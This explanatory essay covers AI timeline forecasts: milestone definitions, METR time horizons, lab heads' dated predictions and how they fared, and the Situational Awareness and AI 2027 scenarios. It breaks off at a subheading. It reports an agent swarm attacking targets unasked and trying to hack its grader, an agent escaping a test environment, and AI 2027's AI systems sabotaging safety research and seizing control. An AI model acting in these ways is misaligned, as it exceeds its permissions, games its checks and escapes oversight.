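# Short AI timelines at labs, funders and governments, and what it would cost if they are wrong

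## What is an AI timeline, and when has one failed?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated milestone, such as writing all of a company's software or matching top experts at every kind of mental work. Careful forecasters give a probability for each year, though most listeners remember a single date. A timeline is short if it gives at least a 50% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, will arrive by the end of 2030. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord repeats the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant ten to twenty years, which is about what many people with long timelines expect now.

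Four groups make these forecasts or act on them. Labs are the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their heads have predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, will arrive within a few years. Funders are philanthropies that pay for research on AI's risks and for the careers of the people doing it. Governments follow the technology partly through public safety institutes that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Scenario writers describe the arrival of advanced AI as a story with dates, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues did in *AI 2027* (2025).

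### The milestones in order

AGI is the milestone people name most often, but it is also the least precisely defined. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers notice the haze thickening but can't name the step on which they entered the cloud, though everyone agrees later that they walked through it. He thinks it is already debatable whether current systems are inside the cloud. When a forecast of "AGI by 2028" comes due, people could therefore honestly disagree about whether it had come true.

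For this reason the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the word and uses narrower milestones. The definitions below follow the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and the later wording in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Milestone, earliest first | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A lab would sooner lose all its human software engineers than its coding AI |
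| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A lab would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks |

The order of the milestones assumes that once AI does the coding, a lab can build its experiments faster, but somebody still has to choose which ones to run and interpret the results. The AI Futures Project calls that skill research taste, and a SAR has as much of it as the best human researcher. On this view, AI systems can then build better AI systems, which is called recursive self-improvement, and broader abilities follow. Nobody knows how quickly this would happen. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 30% chance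 that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder in less than a year and a 60% chance that it would in less than three years. So the four milestones might arrive almost together or many years apart.

Transformative AI does not fit on this ladder, because it is defined by AI's effects on the world. Ord's examples are AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly distinguishes the time until a system has some capability, the time until it has some effect in the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

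Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap reflects how people interpreted the questions.

A date conveys little unless it is clear which milestone it refers to and how likely that milestone is thought to be by then. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, has attached 2028 to three different forecasts. In April 2025, he gave AGI an even chance of arriving by that year. A year later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as his even-chance date for the Automated Coder. On the TED-AI curve that Ord reproduces, 2028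 is Kokotajlo's single most likely year, although he gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would exist by then. Two people who both say "2028" may mean different milestones, or they may mean the same milestone but differ about whether they expect it by that year or merely think that year likelier than any other.

### The time horizon

Much of the evidence behind these dates comes from one measure, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by the evaluation nonprofit METR, defines it as the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which an AI should succeed with a given reliability. METR has people and AI systems attempt the same software tasks, then fits a curve of each AI's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because AI systems are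 more reliable on shorter tasks. An AI with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes, since the length refers to human working time.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks about a working week long, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. To forecast a date for the Automated Coder from that trend, a forecaster must also guess how long a horizon the job requires. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his guess from an 80% horizon of three years to one of one year. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Four months earlier he had been unsure whether the job required a horizon of one month or a hundred years. Those lengths differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings, so choosing one over the other moves the date by more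 than three years even if the trend holds.

The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. They found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Raising an AI's horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes past increases an unreliable guide to how hard future increases of the same multiple will be.

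Success at the original tasks was easy to check, which is not true of much research. METR's update of November 2026 added more open-ended work, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. A long horizon on checkable tasks is thus better evidence for an Automated Coder than for a SAR. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts the measure even for everyday work inside the labs. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports from internal use, and 41 times as long as Google's. If he is right, a model could pass the Automated Coder's threshold on the benchmark while no lab would be willing to replace its engineers. METR is also cautious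 about the measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### The most likely year and the halfway year

A forecast spread over years has a mode, the single most likely year, and a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has an even chance of arriving. In AI timelines the median is later than the mode, because AI cannot arrive before today but could take decades, so the curve rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly. On the TED-AI curve that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo's mode is 2028, his median is 2030, and his 10th to 90th percentiles run from 2027 to some point after 2050.

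*AI 2027* is named after the mode of its forecasts. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to its front page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In the same post, the project complains that the Guardian, the Independent and other papers compared the old mode with a newer figure based on medians, exaggerating how much the forecasts had changed.

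A story told step by step also runs faster than its writers expect events to happen. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, points out that someone who always writes down the most plausible next event leaves out every delay that is individually unlikely, and that surprises can slow development more than they can speed it up. Lifland gives an example with numbers in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP. If some wild event has a 3% chance of happening in any month, the story never includes it, because in each month it probably won't happen. Over thirty months, though, the chance of at least one such event is about 60%.

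If 2027 passes without AGI, that would be consistent with Kokotajlo's forecast but would still count somewhat against him. When the scenario came out, he gave about a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If a sceptic had given only 5%, and a reader had trusted the two equally, the reader's trust should shift from 50–50 to about 61–39 in the sceptic's favour, because the sceptic gave 95% to what happened and Kokotajlo gave 60%. Even if Kokotajlo learned nothing else, his own median would move to the date by which he had originally given AGI a 70% chance of arriving.

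If 2027 passed without TED-AI, that would count more heavily against the forecasts of late 2026. In November Lifland and colleagues all expected a SAR in 2027, and their probabilities of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Against the same sceptic, a forecaster at 65% would be left with only about 27% of the reader's trust. Few listeners do this arithmetic, and Ord remarks that most people take a named year as the point after which they can complain that the event hasn't happened.

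### Four outcomes that people could call wrong

The mildest failure is a slip of a year or two. Any forecast with a median of 2028 already gives a large probability to 2029 and 2030, and the reasoning behind it could be right about everything except speed. Mowshowitz, who gives a SAR in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance, writes that he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028, even if no one tries to slow down.

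A slip of a decade or more would count against short timelines, even though forecasters who hold them have allowed for it. In December 2025 Lifland put his 90th percentile for the Automated Coder at 2085, and Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would be no AGI even in 2050. The AI Futures Project says limits on chips, investment or energy could cause such a delay, as could a failure to build AI that keeps learning on the job. Kokotajlo was not certain that AGI would arrive by 2050, but he would still have been mistaken if it didn't. A forecaster who had given a 60% chance of no AGI by then would deserve ten times as much credit relative to him as before.

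AI might also arrive on time but change the economy slowly. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that AGI could shorten the gap between invention and economic effect by installing itself, doing the work of the IT departments and consultants that companies once needed to adopt computers. He also finds the argument that regulation would lengthen the gap very strong. If the gap were long, a forecast of TED-AI would come true while a forecast of transformative AI, on Ord's definition, would not. Anyone who had borrowed against AI revenue would have trouble repaying, even though AI had arrived on time.

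Finally, a predicted date might pass because people deliberately slowed development. Lifland and colleagues forecast a SAR in 2027 on the condition that nobody slows development substantially and deliberately. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is a recommendation, superintelligence would have come in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments hold it back until 2040. An observer in 2031 who knew only the predicted date would think the prediction had failed. To judge it fairly, the observer would need to know whether governments or labs had restrained themselves, and what the labs could have built otherwise. Nobody can observe the latter directly, so a forecaster has an easy excuse, which is worth accepting only if they wrote the condition down beforehand and the slowdown is a matter of record.

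Judging whether a timeline has failed requires a milestone precise enough to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a precise version of Anthropic's "powerful AI" before estimating the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%.

### When a commitment becomes a bet

A forecast is easy to revise, but spending, career choices and laws are harder to reverse. A commitment is a bet on short timelines if it is worthwhile only when the milestone comes early, or if nobody can undo it when the milestone does not come early. A one-year grant to test next year's models is not much of a bet, since the funder can stop when the year is up. A foundation that spends its whole endowment by 2029 has made a bet on short timelines, because it will have nothing to give in 2035.

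Suppose a commitment is worth *A* if the milestone comes by the date the plan relies on and *B* if it does not, and let *p* be the chance that it comes by then. The commitment's expected value is *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*. In a pure bet, *B* is zero, or negative if the commitment does lasting damage. If a steadier use of the same resources is worth *C* in either case, a bet with *B* at zero is the better choice only if *A* is more than *C*/*p*. The bet must therefore be worth more than two and a half times as much as the steady option if it succeeds when *p* is 40%, and more than ten times as much when *p* is 10%.

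Betting on an early date can be reasonable even for people who think that date is unlikely. Someone who gives 2028 a one-in-five chance might still spend a year preparing for it because they think effort will matter most if AI comes while the world is unprepared. Ord calls this hedging when it shifts a set of plans somewhat further towards early dates than the probabilities alone would, and he wants governments, civil society and academics to do more of it. He is less sure about the professionals who already work on AI's risks. He suspects that they may have gone past hedging and begun to bet, but he adds that it is hard to know the full range of what they are doing.

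## What have the heads of AI labs predicted, and how have their dates moved?

Many of the early dates that newspapers quote come from five men. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which he founded with Shane Legg, now its chief AGI scientist. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI. All five see AI models before the public does, so they may know something outsiders don't, but they also have a financial interest in selling those models.

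The heads of AI labs do not all forecast the same thing. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he defines it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It works alone for days or weeks, runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and needs no body. Hassabis sets a higher standard, requiring every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the great scientists and artists (Kahn 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). In a conversation with Amodei at Davos, transcribed by the World Economic Forum, he also included working robots in that standard.

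Legg's "minimal AGI" only has to do the mental tasks an ordinary person can, while Musk talks about AI smarter than any human. Altman has used several milestones. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he and two co-founders wrote about AI that exceeds expert skill in most fields. His firmest dates are for an "intern-level" research assistant and then a "legitimate AI researcher", as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Hassabis revised his date twice between April and October 2026, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻.

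Their main statements since 2023 follow, grouped by speaker. Years in brackets count forward from the day of the statement.

| Speaker and date | Milestone | Forecast | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Aug 2023 | AI that talks for an hour like a well-educated person | Could be two or three years (2025–26) | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast |
| Amodei, Oct 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026, or much later | Essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* |
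| Anthropic, Mar 2025 | Powerful AI | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | Submission to the US government, quoted by Redwood Research |
| Amodei, Mar 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Three to six months (by Sept 2025) | Talk at the Council on Foreign Relations |
| Amodei, Jan 2026 | AI does most or all of a software engineer's work | Might be six to 12 months (by Jan 2027) | Davos, World Economic Forum transcript |
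| Amodei, Jan 2026 | AI better than people at everything | Maybe one to two years, perhaps a little longer (2027–28) | The same conversation |
| Altman, May 2023 | AI above expert level in most fields | "Conceivable" within ten years (by 2033) | OpenAI post |
| Altman, Sept 2024 | Superintelligence | Possible in "a few thousand days" (2030–32) | Essay, *The Intelligence Age* |
| Altman, Jan 2025 | First AI agents join the workforce | May happen in 2025 | Blog post, *Reflections* |
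| Altman, June 2025 | AI that can work out novel insights | Likely in 2026 | Essay, *The Gentle Singularity* |
| Altman, Oct 2025 | Intern-level research assistant | Plausible by Sept 2026 | Livestream, quoted by Ammon News |
| Altman, Oct 2025 | Legitimate AI researcher | Plausible by Mar 2028 | The same livestream |
| Hassabis, May 2023 | AGI | A few years, maybe within a decade (by 2033) | *Wall Street Journal* event |
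| Hassabis, 2025 | All human cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade | Recalled by the moderator at Davos |
| Hassabis, Jan 2026 | The same | 50% by the end of the decade, and also "five to 10 years" (2031–36) | Davos, World Economic Forum transcript |
| Hassabis, Apr 2026 | AGI | Very likely within five years (by 2031) | Interview, reported by 澎湃新闻 |
| Hassabis, June 2026 | AGI | Three to five years, give or take one (2029–31) | Stanford business school, reported by 澎湃新闻 |
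| Hassabis, Oct 2026 | AGI | Two to three years (2028–29) | *Wall Street Journal* interview, reported by 澎湃新闻 |
| Legg, Oct 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast |
| Google DeepMind, Apr 2025 | AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at non-physical tasks | Plausible by 2030 | Paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* |
| Legg, Dec 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | Google DeepMind's podcast |
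| Musk, Mar 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | Probably in 2025 | Post on X |
| Musk, Jan 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | By the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Davos |

Only Hassabis and Legg gave percentages. The others said "may", "plausible" or "probably", which makes their forecasts hard to score. If Altman thought an event had a 30% chance, "may" was accurate whether or not it happened.

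Press reports often drop these hedges. Kahn reported in *Fortune* that Amodei had told a Davos audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. In the transcript of his conversation with Hassabis, Amodei says that models "might be" six to 12 months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do. He also stands by a jobs forecast there, but only for entry-level white-collar work, over one to five years.

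### Fixed dates and fixed distances

Legg's forecast has hardly changed. In 2011 he wrote on his blog that his mean date for human-level AI was 2028, and in December 2025 he still gave minimal AGI an even chance by then. Altman's date for an AI researcher, March 2028, has also not changed so far. It was 29 months away when he named it and is 15 months away now.

Musk's predicted date has stayed about two years away. In March 2024 it was the end of 2025, 21 months off. In January 2026 he put the outer limit at the end of 2027, 23 months off. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a sceptical blog post, complains that he pushes back his AGI forecast by twelve months every January. A forecast that is always a year or two away gives almost no information about when to expect the event.

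Amodei's forecast date has moved later, but by less than the time that has passed. In March 2025 Anthropic's forecast centred on about January 2027, 22 months ahead. In January 2026 Amodei's estimate of one to two years centred on about July 2027, 18 months ahead, so the date had slipped by about six months in ten. In his essay that month he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", a phrase he credited to an essay he had published fifteen months earlier. When the moderator at Davos reminded him that he had forecast Nobel-level models by 2026 or 2027, he answered that he didn't think this would turn out to be far off.

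Hassabis is the only lab head whose date jumped, and the size of the jump depends on which of his January 2026 forecasts is the starting point. One was that AGI would arrive in five to ten years, a range with its midpoint in mid-2033. In October he forecast two to three years, with a midpoint in spring 2029, so his date came forward by about four years in nine months. But in January he had also told the Davos audience that he still gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade, and measured from that forecast his date moved by only a year or two. The two January forecasts are hard to reconcile, because the five-to-ten-year range starts at about the date by which he gave AGI an even chance.

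Some of the change in Hassabis's date may come from how he defines AGI. In January he insisted that it must have "all" human cognitive abilities. 澎湃新闻 keeps that word in its account of the October interview, but Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gives his definition as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. If he now means a broad range, he has loosened his definition as well as brought the date forward. But InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports that he still expects AGI to differ from current models by thinking consistently and proposing original ideas.

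### Why Hassabis and Amodei disagreed at Davos

At Davos, Amodei said he expects labs to build models that are good at coding and AI research, then use them to build the next models faster. He said some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code themselves and only edited what the model wrote. He was unsure how quickly this loop would close, because AI can't speed up every step. Chips still have to be manufactured, and training a model still takes time. He thought the process could take a few years but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

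Hassabis agreed that coding and mathematics would be automated, because a computer can check the answers. A chemist who predicts that a compound will work may have to make and test it, which takes time. He thought it much harder to come up with the right question or theory, and suspected that "one or two missing ingredients" remained. In a later talk that Kahn reports, he said AI still needed to learn continuously and from a few examples, and needed better long-term memory, reasoning and planning. He doubted that the loop could close in messier fields without AGI. Amodei thought their timelines differed mainly because they disagreed about how fast the loop would close on coding.

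Events since then mostly bear on the part they agreed about. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in September AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, though nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. These are great achievements, but they are in fields where Hassabis already expected automation to work, and they are weaker evidence about experimental science or about who chooses the questions.

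澎湃新闻 gives the progress of Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis also runs, as one reason for his October change. Isomorphic hoped to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026. This progress is evidence that AI can help design drugs, but thin evidence that it will soon match every ability of the human mind.

### The predictions that have fallen due

The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) records prominent forecasts, sets a rule for judging each one and compares them with dated evidence. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts. Three were from lab heads, and the site graded all three as missed. The only hit came from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Because the site picks the "loudest" predictions, its tally overstates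 how often forecasts fail in general.

Musk's prediction that an AI smarter than any person would exist by the end of 2025 was the most clearly wrong, and he has since given a new date for the same milestone.

Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025. The Ledger graded the forecast missed, and the forum post *2025 in AI predictions* marked it false "in the relevant sense", arguing that counting lines of code is the wrong measure. A model can write most of the lines while people still decide what to build and repair what breaks. Intelligibberish adds that after the deadline passed, the claim came to be about Anthropic alone. Still, some of Anthropic's engineers had stopped writing code by January 2026, so within his own company his forecast was only months early.

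Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025 is harder to judge, because he wrote only that it "may" happen and there is no agreed test for joining the workforce. The Ledger graded it as missed. Most outside forecasters erred in the other direction. According to Todd, they expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

OpenAI forecast an intern-level assistant by September 2026, and that month it announced that, by its own assessment, it had succeeded. Ammon News quotes the company as saying that people direct the system and give it clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an expert a few days. This is believable, because the best models have week-long time horizons. But "intern-level" is a loose term, which gave OpenAI a good deal of freedom to decide when it had got there. Its forecast of a researcher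 by March 2028 needs a stricter test, which the company could publish beforehand. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 clearly fulfilled Altman's forecast that it would find novel insights that year.

Two of Amodei's forecasts will soon reach their deadlines. He forecast that models would do most or all of a software engineer's work by January 2027, and that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. AI now meets one part of his definition of powerful AI, since it proves theorems that people could not. The definition also requires Nobel-level ability across most fields and reliable independent work over weeks, so a famous proof alone would not show that powerful AI has arrived.

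Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked a wider set of forecasts against eighteen months of progress. He found that lab heads were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. Almost everyone else underestimated the speed of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054, but AI did so 28 years sooner. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd is not neutral, having argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he published his own errors, and anyone can check the figures.

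Todd's rule implies multiplying the wait a lab head predicts by one to three. For the forecasts still open, that puts OpenAI's AI researcher between March 2028 and early 2033, and Hassabis's AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. But Todd took the rule from forecasts about the next few months. It is unknown whether lab heads are equally reliable about the next few years, because hardly any of their longer forecasts have reached their target dates.

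### The commercial motive

Intelligibberish calls the forecasts marketing that earns headlines and draws investment. The accusation clearly has some merit. A lab needs a great deal of money for computing before its revenue covers its costs, and an investor who expects AI to do most mental work by 2028 will pay more for a share than one who expects it in 2050. At Davos, while Anthropic was raising money, the moderator asked Amodei whether independent labs could last until the revenue arrived. He replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, from about $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025, as its models grew more capable. Early dates also help with hiring, since few researchers want to join a company that expects to build such AI later than its rivals.

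The need to attract investors explains why a lab head might prefer an early date, but it explains the differences between lab heads less well. Google pays for DeepMind, so Hassabis needed outside investors less than Amodei or Altman did, and for years he gave later dates than they did, which fits the accusation. Then in 2026 he brought his date forward while still working for Google. His drug company, Isomorphic, raised $2.1 billion in May, but its investors have little need of AGI by 2029.

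Sceptics can have a commercial interest too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Davos audience that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. He had left Meta two months earlier to found a company that builds a different kind of AI. His argument could still be right, as could Amodei's.

Track records are a better guide than motives to whether lab heads' dates can be trusted. If the dates were mostly advertising, lab heads' predictions that could be checked within a year should have been wrong by a wide margin. Musk's were, but Amodei's and Altman's were wrong by months, and people with nothing to sell were wrong by more over the same period.

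### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He cited faster progress since the summer and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets connected with the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could seize control of the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access.

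In November, Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for a law, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

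On the same day, 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and loosen the limits as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI also says that after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

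These steps are some evidence that the men believe what they say, since a company that saw its dates as mere advertising would have little reason to hold back its own next model. But insincerity was never the main weakness of the forecasts. Amodei could be sincere and still be wrong about how quickly the loop closes, and a delay at Anthropic adds no new evidence on that question. His warning about the internet has a date, but it concerns a swarm of hacking agents, which could arrive years before an AI that matches Nobel winners across most fields.

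Altman and Brockman made a similar proposal in 2023, suggesting that labs might agree to limit capability growth to a certain rate per year. At the time, they thought it only conceivable that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years. Asking for limits therefore does not by itself show that they think superintelligence is close.

The labs have also given up little. Six weeks is a short delay if the danger is six to 12 months away, as Amodei estimates, and the OpenAI proposal doesn't specify a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. A lab would lose less ground by accepting shared limits than by slowing down alone, because the limits would also bind its rivals. Caution also helps with recruitment. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down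 why.

The slowdowns recorded so far are too small to explain missing a predicted date by much. Anthropic's six-week slowdown could explain powerful AI arriving in spring 2027 instead of early 2027, but not in 2030.

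## How did written scenarios set out and revise the dates?

Scenario writers publish the reasoning behind their dates, which lab heads rarely do, so a reader can find the assumption that produces a date, change it and see how far the date moves. Two of the best-known works of this kind point to 2027, and former OpenAI employees led both.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his 165-page essay in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that, by his account, he had only asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, so he, like the lab heads, had a financial interest in early dates.

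In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He wrote that AI had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he asked what had driven the change and whether it would continue. According to the abstract of a talk he gave, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the computing power used to train leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms added about as much again. Together they made a tenfold gain each year. At that rate, the four years after GPT-4's release in March 2023 would bring another ten-thousandfold gain by 2027.

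He also counted what he called unhobbling, changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks. According to the forum post *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, he converted all these gains into a single measure, effective compute, which is the extra computing power that would have had the same result.

Anyone can check the growth in computing power. The other half of the argument is that another ten-thousandfold gain would produce another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-school student. That is much harder to check, because no single school year describes a system that can prove famous theorems but designed evaluations that METR could not use.

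According to another forum post, *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also expected the American government to start taking superintelligence seriously within a few years and nationalise AGI research. By late 2026 it had not done so.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-writers published *AI 2027* in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025 its agents are unreliable assistants. By early 2026 they code well enough that OpenBrain improves its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as its staff could alone. In early 2027 AI does almost all the lab's coding, and China steals the model. AI systems then take over the research too, each generation builds a better one, and OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about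 a year.

Meanwhile the AI systems have developed goals of their own, and staff see signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research. Somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. If OpenBrain races on, the AI systems build successors that share their goals, robots build more robots from 2028, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If OpenBrain slows down, it spends a few months switching to a safer design, which happens to work, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

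The writers thought the race ending was more likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says they tried to write a happy ending that did not depend on making AI safe within two or three months, but could not make the politics believable.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024. By publication it was only his most likely year, but the team kept it, partly because "it would be annoying to change", as Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five outcomes would be slower.

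The team also published numerical forecasts with the story, but finished the timing forecasts late. Lifland says that moving the story by a year would have been a lot of work, so these forecasts mainly explained the writers' reasoning and did not determine the date. Errors in them therefore count less against the story than critics might suppose, but the forecasts also add less support to 2027 than their detail suggests.

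One forecast extended METR's time horizons until they reached a "superhuman coder". This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder because AI must match a lab's whole coding staff with every person copied thirty times and working thirty times as fast. The other forecast estimated how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI. In an example Lifland gave from memory, a step that would take people three years takes about seven months because AI makes it five times faster. He thinks the estimates of how long people would need were the weakest input, because it is hard even to know how to ask people for them.

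### How the AI Futures Model arrives at a date

In December 2025 the group replaced both forecasts with the AI Futures Model, which estimates a date for the Automated Coder in six steps.

1. Plot METR's time horizons against effective compute. Using effective compute in place of the calendar lets the forecast slow down if labs run short of chips or staff.
2. Choose the shape of the curve. On an exponential curve, each doubling of the horizon takes the same multiple of effective compute. On a superexponential curve, each doubling takes less than the one before.
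3. Choose the horizon that an Automated Coder needs, and read off the curve how much effective compute that implies.
4. Project the leading lab's chips, staff and experiments year by year, and convert them into better algorithms. Each improvement takes more research than the last, but AI coders speed up the research.
5. Find the date when effective compute reaches the required amount. Repeat the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to get a probability for each year.
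6. Adjust the result for whatever the model leaves out. In December 2025 Lifland moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data.

The AI Futures Project reports that switching Kokotajlo's curve from superexponential to exponential would have pushed his forecast date for the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034. If he had also assumed that horizons were doubling every four months, as they had done recently, the date would have been 2030.

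Lifland argues that some future AI will beat the best people at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so he favours a superexponential one. He also thinks that going from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year ones takes far fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. Even if he is right, these arguments do not determine when the curve turns upwards. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast and worked at METR when they recorded it, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and put the upturn in 2045. Lifland replied that this problem is unavoidable until forecasters agree on a trend to extend.

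Effective compute is also why these forecasts give a substantial chance to dates decades away. Lifland expects growth in chips and research staff to slow sharply in the 2030s, since nobody can keep multiplying investment at the recent rate. If AI hasn't automated research by then, each later year will bring less progress.

#### Using uplift instead

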